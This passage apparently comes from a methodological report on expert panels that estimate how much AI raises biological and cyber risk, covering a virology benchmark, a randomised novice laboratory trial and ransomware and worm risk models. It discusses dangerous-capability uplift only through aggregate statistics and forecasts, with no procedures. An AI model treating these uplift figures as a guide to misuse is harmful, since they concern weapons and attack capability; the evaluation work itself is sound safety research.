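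Asking about the whole community also gives the integrator a way to handle outliers. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. Equal weighting on a panel of five would give this view a weight of one in five. But if everyone on the panel, including the outlier, agrees that only one in a hundred specialists would hold it, the integrator can give it that weight instead. In the example with five estimates of severe shaking, the lower weight would reduce the average from 21 times the majority's figure to about twice that figure.

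Treating an expert as an outlier is riskier on a mixed panel. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as someone whose view is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the other experts find solid. An AI specialist among nine biologists could meet both conditions simply because the biologists can't judge evidence about AI. Dividing the question by discipline helps because other AI specialists would then judge that evidence. The community the integrator has in mind also matters, because a survey of everyone who publishes on AI would include many people who have never tested the latest models.

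### How much power does the integrator have?

SSHAC's procedure gives the integrator a lot of power. Budnitz and colleagues say that the integrator should aim to represent the panel and the wider community, not act as a "super-expert" who decides which theory is right. They also want experts to see how the integrator combines their judgments, and recommend that independent reviewers follow the work from the start. But in rare cases they would let the integrator reduce an expert's weight or remove the expert.

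In its review, an appendix to the 1997 guidance, the National Research Council supported the procedure for difficult and important questions but warned that a strong integrator will have "a major influence on the outcome". The reviewers knew of no objective way to test whether a small panel can accurately represent a whole community's views. If the integrator misjudges what researchers in general believe, it may be impossible to prove. The full procedure is also expensive, and the Council expected organisers to use it almost exclusively for major critical facilities.

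The integrator of a divided uplift question also gains power by deciding where to split the question and who answers each part. Suppose one step of the procedure requires the novice to notice a mistake and ask the AI system how to fix it. The AI specialist puts the chance of success at 0.8 and the biologist at 0.2. Either expert could reasonably be assigned this step, and the final answer changes fourfold depending on whose figure the integrator uses. The best protection is probably to publish both results and the reasons for preferring one.

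### People who know both fields

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates require people who know a field deeply and also know enough about AI, and that such people are even rarer than other domain experts. This was the opinion of a small group with no accuracy scores to support it. If they are right, there are too few such people to fill a panel, which is a reason to divide the question so that specialists who know only one subject can contribute. It is also a reason for caution, because a panel with nobody who knows both subjects may split the question in the wrong place or miss how one factor affects another.

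Organisers who find one or two people with both kinds of knowledge could therefore ask them to write the questions and check how the parts fit together, instead of giving them two votes out of twelve. This would give the integrator more power, but the integrator would at least understand both halves of the calculation. The shortage may also ease, since Jackson and colleagues expect practical understanding of how AI systems work, and of how they affect particular fields, to become more widespread.

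### Should a panel ask for the total directly?

Some people think it is a mistake to break the question up. They would give domain scientists a detailed description of the AI system, including everything that testers have seen it do, and ask them for the total, such as the yearly damage from cyberattacks if a company released it. Murray and colleagues' models of cyber risk instead ask about each step of an attack and calculate the damage from the answers.

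The main argument for asking directly is that a calculation includes only what its designers thought of. If AI doubles the success rate of attacks, a simple model doubles the expected damage. But more criminals may attack once it becomes more profitable, and companies that are losing more money may improve their defences. The easiest targets may have been robbed already. Governments could step in, defenders could use the same AI system to repair their own software, and attackers could invent methods that no model includes. An expert who answers the direct question can take all of this into account, even if they can't put a number on each part.

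Supporters of direct questions also argue that agreement about the steps doesn't guarantee agreement about the total. Experts who agree about every step but would disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps combine. If the organisers calculate the total using only their own method of combining the steps, they hide this disagreement and make the result look more certain than it is.

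People who build step-by-step models reply that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, though they often interpret even those differently. With a broad question, one expert may imagine a criminal gang attacking small companies while another imagines a government attacking a power grid. Their answers would differ even if they agreed about AI. Narrow questions make it easier to tell real disagreement from misunderstanding. Some older research also found that people make better estimates when they split a question into parts, although that finding may not apply to AI.

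A direct answer is also less useful for deciding what to do. A company can't tell from a total of $2 billion in damage whether to stop its model from writing malware or from finding weaknesses in software. With a calculation, the company can change one factor and see how much the total falls, and critics can point to the number they reject.

Supporters of direct questions can accept much of this. They are happy for experts to use rough calculations and explain their reasoning, as long as the experts make the final judgment. The model builders admit that they may lose the gains from better answers about the steps when they combine those answers, particularly if they treat the steps as independent. They also have no good answer to the suggestion that different interpretations of a broad question might be useful, because averaging the resulting answers covers more possibilities. Neither side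 has tested the two approaches against each other on questions about AI.

The choice may depend on what the panel is for. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that deciding whether a system has crossed a risk threshold and deciding which safeguards work best may need different models. Where there is time, organisers can ask for both kinds of answer. In the two-factor example, they would ask the AI specialist and the biologist for their own totals, show them the combined figure of 9%, and ask whether they accept it. If the AI specialist still says 30%, he may know about a kind of help that the biologist's 0.1 leaves out. Or he may just be reluctant to give up his guess about laboratory work, so he should have to explain what the calculation is missing.

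## Evidence from biology: who predicted test scores and a laboratory trial correctly?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and forecasters about major risks, ran two panels whose forecasts about AI and biology can now be compared with results. One panel predicted when AI would match top virologists on a test, and the other predicted how many novices would complete a set of laboratory tasks with and without AI. Both panels included domain scientists and superforecasters, but neither treated AI specialists as a separate group, so the results can't show whether AI specialists would have predicted better than biologists.

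### A virology test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the first survey, conducted in 2025 with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty members from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Fifty-nine percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. Some probably knew a lot about AI too, but the institute classified them only by their knowledge of biology and biosecurity.

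The experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. FRI then asked for new estimates assuming AI had reached various levels of ability. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the probability at 1.5%, and the superforecasters answered similarly.

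FRI also asked when AI would reach each level. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, created the test and describes it in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of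 the virologists on the questions they had answered.

A high score means that a model gives the advice that a few experienced virologists agreed on. Developers were still using the test in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

The forecasters were wrong partly because they underestimated existing models. When SecureBio ran older models on the test, it found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already outperformed the median virologist. Matching the best team is harder than beating the median individual, but forecasters who had known this result would probably not have expected it to take until after 2030. The result surprised SecureBio's own researchers. A panel might therefore gain more from having current models tested just before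 it meets than from any change in how it weights its members. Forecasters have also tended to expect AI's cybersecurity abilities later than they arrived.

### The laboratory trial

The second survey was about a randomised trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures how AI affects laboratory work. Forecasters had almost no base rate because earlier laboratory trials had been tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists one with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and the pilot study with ten.

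*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before they knew their group. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with hardly any instructions. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

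The main measure was the percentage of participants who completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
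| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

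They also combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main result. Still, people with AI got further at almost every step, and those who succeeded at cell culture did so about six days earlier. Together, the results suggest that AI helped a little and make a very large effect unlikely.

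The table also shows the error that comes from multiplying success rates as if the steps were independent. For the internet group, 55% × 18% × 12% is about 1.2%, but 6.6% of the group completed all three core tasks. For the AI group, the product is about 2.0%, but the actual rate was 5.2%. A panel that multiplied the correct rates for each task would still have underestimated the internet group's success by a factor of more than five. It would also have predicted a higher success rate for the AI group, which in fact had the lower one. The steps were not independent because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks, and nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture.

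### Who came closest?

Before the results were known, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each trial group would complete the three core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts for three sets of respondents, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), and the success rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

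| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Trial planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters were nearly right about the internet group, while the virologists were far too optimistic. Everyone was too optimistic about the AI group, but the superforecasters were much less so.

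This ranking is based on success rates, but a panel on uplift has to estimate the gap between the rates with and without AI. The superforecasters were slightly closer on the difference, but the virologists were closer on the ratio. The virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, which is also close to the statistical model's later estimate of 1.4 for a typical task. These ratios come from group medians, so they may not match what individual virologists believed. Even so, the figures don't show that the superforecasters predicted uplift better.

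The virologists' biggest mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI, a question about their own subject that requires no knowledge of AI. This is a problem for dividing the question by discipline, because domain scientists would normally supply that figure. Perhaps the virologists were thinking of students with a supervisor nearby, or had forgotten how hard the work was at first. The trial's planners made a similar mistake after consulting experts and running pilot tests. Biologists' ideas about which tasks are hard may also need checking. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult for novices, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

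The differences between the groups of forecasters are also statistically weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found p-values of 0.065 for the AI forecasts and 0.179 for the internet-only forecasts. A p-value of 0.065 means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 6.5% of the time if the groups had the same average. When they compared the superforecasters with all the domain experts, the p-values were 0.239 for the AI forecasts and 0.727 for the internet-only ones. None of these is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests compare averages, which a few extreme answers can distort, so they could have missed a real difference between typical members.

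Parry and colleagues therefore also used a bootstrap, which creates many simulated panels by drawing respondents at random from the real one, some more than once. In more than 75% of these panels, the superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups of novices, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The order differed in up to a quarter of the simulated panels, though Parry and colleagues call it robust. The bootstrap also doesn't test whether low forecasts would be right in another trial. If 35% of the AI group had succeeded, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters.

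Some further evidence favors the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and picked out the most accurate fifth, which contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If the groups had been equally accurate, the chance of a top 15 without any virologists would have been less than 2%. But because all 12 questions were about the same trial, a generally pessimistic person would have done well on many of them. Parry and colleagues say that one noisy result does not settle whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field.

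This is modest evidence for including superforecasters on a panel, particularly to estimate what people can do without AI. It does not support preferring them to AI specialists, because there was no group of AI specialists to compare them with.

### A mistake that no weighting could fix

Every group's median forecast for the novices with AI was at least 16%, but the result was 5.2%. No weighted average of these medians could have been below 16%, because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest input. Giving all the weight to the superforecasters would have produced 16%, about three times the actual rate, and weighting the superforecasters and the virologists equally would have produced 28%.

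The small number of successes doesn't explain the overestimate. With four successes among 77 people, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so even the superforecasters' median forecast was too high. Their 8% forecast for the internet group, however, was well within the range consistent with that group's result.

Giving some panel members more weight could have worked if any of them had predicted 5% or less. But the organisers would have had to identify those people in advance from their answers to similar questions, and hardly any similar trials existed. Averaging the members' full probability distributions would probably have given 5% some chance, but the central estimate would still have been too high if most members' estimates were.

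Extremizing, which moves a forecast away from 50%, would not have been a sensible remedy either. Squaring the odds seems to improve the superforecasters' 16% by turning it into about 3.5%, but it also turns their nearly correct 8% for the internet group into less than 1%. The method is also meant for the probability of a single event, whereas these forecasts are about the share of people who will succeed.

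More evidence would have helped more than different weights. If the respondents had known that 6.6% of the internet group would succeed, and had kept the ratios implied by their medians, they would have forecast between 9% and 15% for the AI group, instead of between 16% and 40%. If they had kept the differences in percentage points instead, their forecasts would have been between 15% and 22%. All of these are still too high, but the virologists' forecast would have been much more accurate in either case.

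An organiser with some money might therefore do well to measure how novices perform without AI before asking anyone about uplift. This baseline also stays useful for longer than a measurement of any particular model. One of the trial's co-authors writes in an article on its lessons, published by METR (2026), that novices' basic ability had been a major point of disagreement, and that a measured baseline will make any larger effect in a future trial easier to interpret.

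### Why did AI help so much more on a computer?

Results on computer-based tasks were much closer to what the forecasters had expected from the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. With AI from roughly the same period as the laboratory trial, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large effect.

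On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. To get a question right, people had to identify every correct statement in a list of four to ten, which is partly why even experts scored low. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison.

The study has some weaknesses. Ten people, alternating between using AI and not using it, did most of the written and multiple-choice work, and some participants found test questions online. AI brought no improvement on one long virology task. Both groups had been given the most important paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed AI's advantage in finding it. If so, the size of the uplift depends heavily on what resources the people without AI have, and a panel needs to specify those resources before it asks for an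 estimate.

AI alone often did better than novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. So novices didn't get the full benefit of the models even when the whole task was on a screen. The laboratory participants may have had the same problem. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could analyse photographs. But people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, so heavier use would not necessarily have helped.

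Many people blamed the gap on tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch somebody do the work. Others doubt that inexperience is much of a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio scientists to argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on this barrier. The high success rate for cell culture in the internet group supports that argument, but the low rates for the other two core tasks do not.

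A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that bad advice was an important part of the explanation. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on molecular cloning, which began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original study had counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of the 60 completed the task.

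Under the original count, 93% of these people had a workable plan, and 21% of those with a workable plan completed the task. Under the new count, 48% had a workable plan, and up to 41% of them completed it. Both pairs multiply to about 20%. A panel could have divided the question between an AI specialist and a biologist. If the AI specialist had predicted that 90% would get a workable plan, and the biologist that 20% of those people would then succeed, both forecasts would have looked excellent when the trial's results came out in February 2026. By November, both would have looked badly wrong, although the combined forecast would still have been about right.

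This makes it harder to test whether specialists judge their own part of a question accurately, because somebody has to decide which part failed. Even the new count doesn't show that AI caused every bad plan, since some participants may have asked poor questions or ignored good advice. Participants with bad plans might also have failed at the practical work even with good ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as the highest plausible figure.

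### What results from mid-2025 still tell us

Participants in the trial started in June 2025 with models that are now old, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and give better answers to badly written questions. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

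Companies' own assessments have changed too. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic does not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, and describes its overall judgment as somewhat uncertain. This is a developer's interpretation of many kinds of evidence, so it can't be compared directly with the percentage of novices who finish three laboratory tasks.

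Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it intends to repeat it, and the co-author writing for METR wants such trials about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Four new leading models came out during the trial. A panel will therefore nearly always have to estimate the uplift from a model newer than the latest trial.

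After FRI's respondents learned the 2025 result, their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, only a result of exactly five successes would fall in that range, and chance alone could easily produce a different number even if the models had not improved.

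That range shows how closely the respondents agreed, and each of them may have been much less certain than it suggests. Their agreement is suspicious because they had seen the trial's result and each other's earlier forecasts, and most now expected next year's figure to be very close to last year's. Before the trial, they had expected AI to help far more than it did. They may now have overcorrected, particularly if bad advice was the main obstacle, since AI developers can fix bad advice much faster than novices can learn practical skills.

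The 2025 trial is therefore a poor basis for estimating what current models add. It is still good evidence about how novices manage without AI, and about the mistake of inferring practical uplift directly from a test score. Forecasters in the two FRI surveys expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, and then overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A panel can't correct both errors by raising or lowering all its estimates about AI.

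### From uplift to the risk of an epidemic

In its second survey, FRI also asked respondents to estimate the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

This 0.3% is surprising because the median expert in the first survey had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists, and AI had done so by the second survey. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions, so the experts didn't necessarily contradict themselves. Perhaps the first group had imagined AI in the 2030s that was better at everything, while the second group knew the score came from models with obvious limitations. In any case, organisers shouldn't assume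 that a panel will adopt its "if AI can do this" estimate once AI can do it.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median among those who had predicted the trial most accurately fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Most respondents had been badly wrong about how much AI helps novices, but learning this hardly changed their views about outbreaks.

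They did expect a larger effect to raise the risk. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The estimate only about doubled, although five times as many novices succeeded with AI. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents, or from people who don't need AI's help, and if obstacles outside the laboratory would still stop most novices.

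A formal risk model makes these assumptions explicit. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents one, built for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Righetti was later a senior author of the Active Site trial. The model covers epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. Its six parameters are the number of people with various educational backgrounds, the share of them who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die.

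A trial's result informs the second parameter. Righetti considers what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10 in 100 people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also gave satisfactory help with planning an attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave slightly lower median probabilities, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

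The uncertainty in Righetti's estimate is much larger than the gap between him and his reviewers. His 90% range for the probability with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and a better estimate of uplift would narrow it only partly, because the other parameters are uncertain too. Safeguards can also greatly change estimates of risk. In FRI's first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

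Righetti's threshold is an increase in percentage points, so the virologists' higher forecasts do not imply a much higher risk. Their medians imply a gain of 10 points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters. Active Site's tasks were easier than making influenza virus, and it supplied all the materials, so its results are not suitable for direct use in the model. But a company using the forecasts as a rough guide would have concluded from the virologists' that AI had just reached the threshold, and from the superforecasters' that it had nearly reached it. In the trial itself, the success rate was slightly lower with AI than without it.

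## Evidence from cybersecurity: does splitting the question expose or reduce disagreement?

When organisers of cybersecurity studies broke an attack into parts and asked about each part, the disagreement usually became easier to locate, but there is little sign that it became smaller. The laboratory trial checked forecasts about novices in biology, but nobody has yet done the same for a panel's estimates of how much AI helps cybercriminals, so these studies can't show who was right.

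None of these studies separates AI specialists from domain scientists. Most of the experts worked on both AI and cybersecurity, and the only comparison between groups is between experts and superforecasters.

### One test and one step of an attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk. SaferAI imagined a criminal group attacking a large American company and divided the scenario into six parts, from the number of such groups to the damage a successful attack would cause. The panel estimated only one part, the chance that a group that had completed the earlier steps would succeed in creating and installing malicious software. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI, and SaferAI gave everyone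 on the panel that figure.

The organisers described the AI by its performance on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 problems from hacking contests. Each problem's difficulty is measured by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The organisers picked five problems, which had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours, and for each one asked for the criminals' chance of success if that was the hardest problem their AI system could solve.

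Nine experts attended a two-hour online workshop in two separate groups, each with members from government and private organisations. They followed the IDEA protocol, with seven and a half minutes per problem to read it and make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise the estimate. Two people left after an hour, and the organisers dropped two others who had misread the question, so five people's estimates remained for the two hardest problems.

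| Hardest problem the AI can solve | Group A, first estimates | Group A, after discussion | Group B, first estimates | Group B, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth of five (about 4 hours) | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |
| Fifth of five (5.5 hours) | 65%, 70%, 75% | 70%, 70%, 75% | 37%, 38% | 38%, 38% |

On the easiest problem, everyone ended up between 25.5% and 30%, including one person who had first answered 75%. The groups moved apart as the problems got harder. On the fourth problem, discussion reduced the spread within Group A from 20 to 5 percentage points, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. An organiser who had run only one group would have concluded that the experts largely agreed.

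Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solved hard problems would greatly help them. Group B thought that contest problems are isolated puzzles, whereas real attacks involve many connected difficulties, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of an AI system. Both groups had the same information about the AI but disagreed about what a test score implies for a criminal's work. Separating one step from the other five did not reduce their disagreement.

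The step was also still ambiguous. Participants asked how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the problem every time or only once. Some said that seeing the problems in order of difficulty had encouraged them to raise their estimate with each one.

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve every problem would raise it to 40–65%. With so few people, the second range mostly reflects how many members of each group remained. Murray and colleagues argue that experiments on what people can do with AI would help, but that more contest problems would not.

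### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI's next study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. It modeled nine kinds of attack. SaferAI asked human experts about one of them, in which a criminal group of about ten people uses ransomware against a small or medium-sized business. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

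The model had ten factors. Some were quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the ransom and the cost of recovery. The others were the chances of succeeding at particular steps. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each factor at each of five levels of AI ability, and gave reasons for each one. The experts followed the IDEA protocol again, but this time they worked on their own schedules. Superforecasters led the online discussion between the two rounds.

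Again, each level of ability meant that the AI could solve a certain benchmark problem and all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues linked some factors to Cybench and others to BountyBench, depending on which benchmark seemed closer to the criminals' task. BountyBench consists of real flaws in published software and has no measure of difficulty, so they had a language model rank its problems in four different ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check part of the result.

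Real AI systems don't solve problems in order of difficulty, so they are hard to place on this scale. The best system on BountyBench at the time had solved five of the 47 problems, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest problem for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed within 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the 15th would have exceeded the limit, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest problems and nothing harder. The real system had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones. A panel can therefore give careful answers about an imaginary system whose abilities differ from the real one's.

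Some factors also had little to do with either benchmark. For example, neither tests persuasion, although a criminal's negotiating skill may affect the ransom.

### Combining the answers one expert at a time

SaferAI turned each expert's range for each factor into a probability distribution. It then ran a simulation many times. Each run picked one expert at random, with equal probability, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated the yearly damage.

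A two-factor example shows why it matters that all the values come from the same person. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 10% chance of success, and another expects 1,000 with a 50% chance.

| | Attacks | Chance of success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Expert 2 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Average of the two totals | | | 255 |
| Product of the average factors | 550 | 30% | 165 |

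Sampling one expert at a time keeps each person's view of AI consistent from one factor to the next. It gives results around 10 and around 500, with an average of 255. Drawing each factor from a randomly chosen expert would lower the average to 165, because it would also produce combinations that neither expert believes, such as 1,000 attacks with a 10% chance of success.

The method also assumes that each expert's answers are worth keeping together as a set. If the first expert knew more about the number of attacks and the second knew more about the chance of success, the best estimate would be 100 × 50%, or 50 successful attacks. The method rules out this combination, but supporters of dividing the question by discipline would want it.

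### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts differed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%. If criminals already succeed at a step half the time, AI can at most double their success rate, but an expert could still predict ten times as many criminal groups.

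The model multiplies quantities together, so differences over them compound in the total. If one expert thinks AI will triple the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack, and another expects no change in any of them, their totals will differ by a factor of 27 even if they agree on every probability.

Much of the disagreement about quantities concerned criminals' behaviour. Some experts argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical, because established gangs may demand a deposit and victims take a known gang more seriously. Others thought newcomers could work without a gang, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. The experts generally accepted that a very capable AI would speed up the technical work, but they were unsure whether groups would then launch more attacks or hold back to avoid attention. Better measurements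 of AI systems would not answer these questions.

SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as they might if they took other people's disagreement as a reason for doubt. It calculated the correlation between the two for each expert. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were much less certain when they were far from the group, while others were about equally certain however far away they were.

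The whole group could be wrong, so these correlations do not measure accuracy, and using them as weights in place of scores on seed questions would be a mistake.

A few answers were probably errors. One expert apparently ignored the baseline for criminals without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability. Slips are easy to make in a questionnaire with 50 questions, and on a panel of nine with equal weights, each person has 11% of the weight.

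### A survey about computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked for estimates of both the parts and the total. GovAI published the report, as well as the model of bioterrorism risk. The report covers worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves, and focuses on those that destroy data or lock it up. It puts the damage from two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively.

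According to the report, the main obstacle to making another one is finding an exceptionally powerful way into widely used software. Respondents estimated the risk twice, first assuming no further progress in AI, and then assuming that freely available AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers overcome this obstacle with three months of full-time work.

GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered the second wave in December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents never discussed their answers with each other.

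The report divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, respondents estimated the chance that at least one member would be willing to release such a worm within a year, and the chance that a member could make one. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of an attack from any class is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

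and multiplying this by the damage from a worm gives the expected damage from the first attack.

The table below applies this formula to the second wave's median answers, assuming no further progress in AI. It leaves out the two weakest classes because respondents gave them almost no chance of making such a worm. Ability is the product of two medians, one for overcoming the main obstacle and one for the remaining work, so the results are rough.

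| | Willing: experts | Willing: superforecasters | Able: experts | Able: superforecasters | Attack: experts | Attack: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal team of 10 | 60% | 90% | 0.05% | 12.5% | 0.03% | 11% |
| State team of 100 | 57% | 18% | 15% | 67% | 8% | 12% |
| State team of 1,000 | 35% | 5% | 92% | 94% | 32% | 5% |
| Any of these | | | | | 38% | 26% |

The experts' and superforecasters' totals are fairly close, but asking only for the total would have missed a large disagreement about where the risk comes from. In the experts' figures, most of it comes from the strongest states, while in the superforecasters' figures, most comes from criminals and weaker states. The difference matters to a company choosing safeguards, because respondents expected safeguards to hinder less skilled attackers much more than sophisticated ones.

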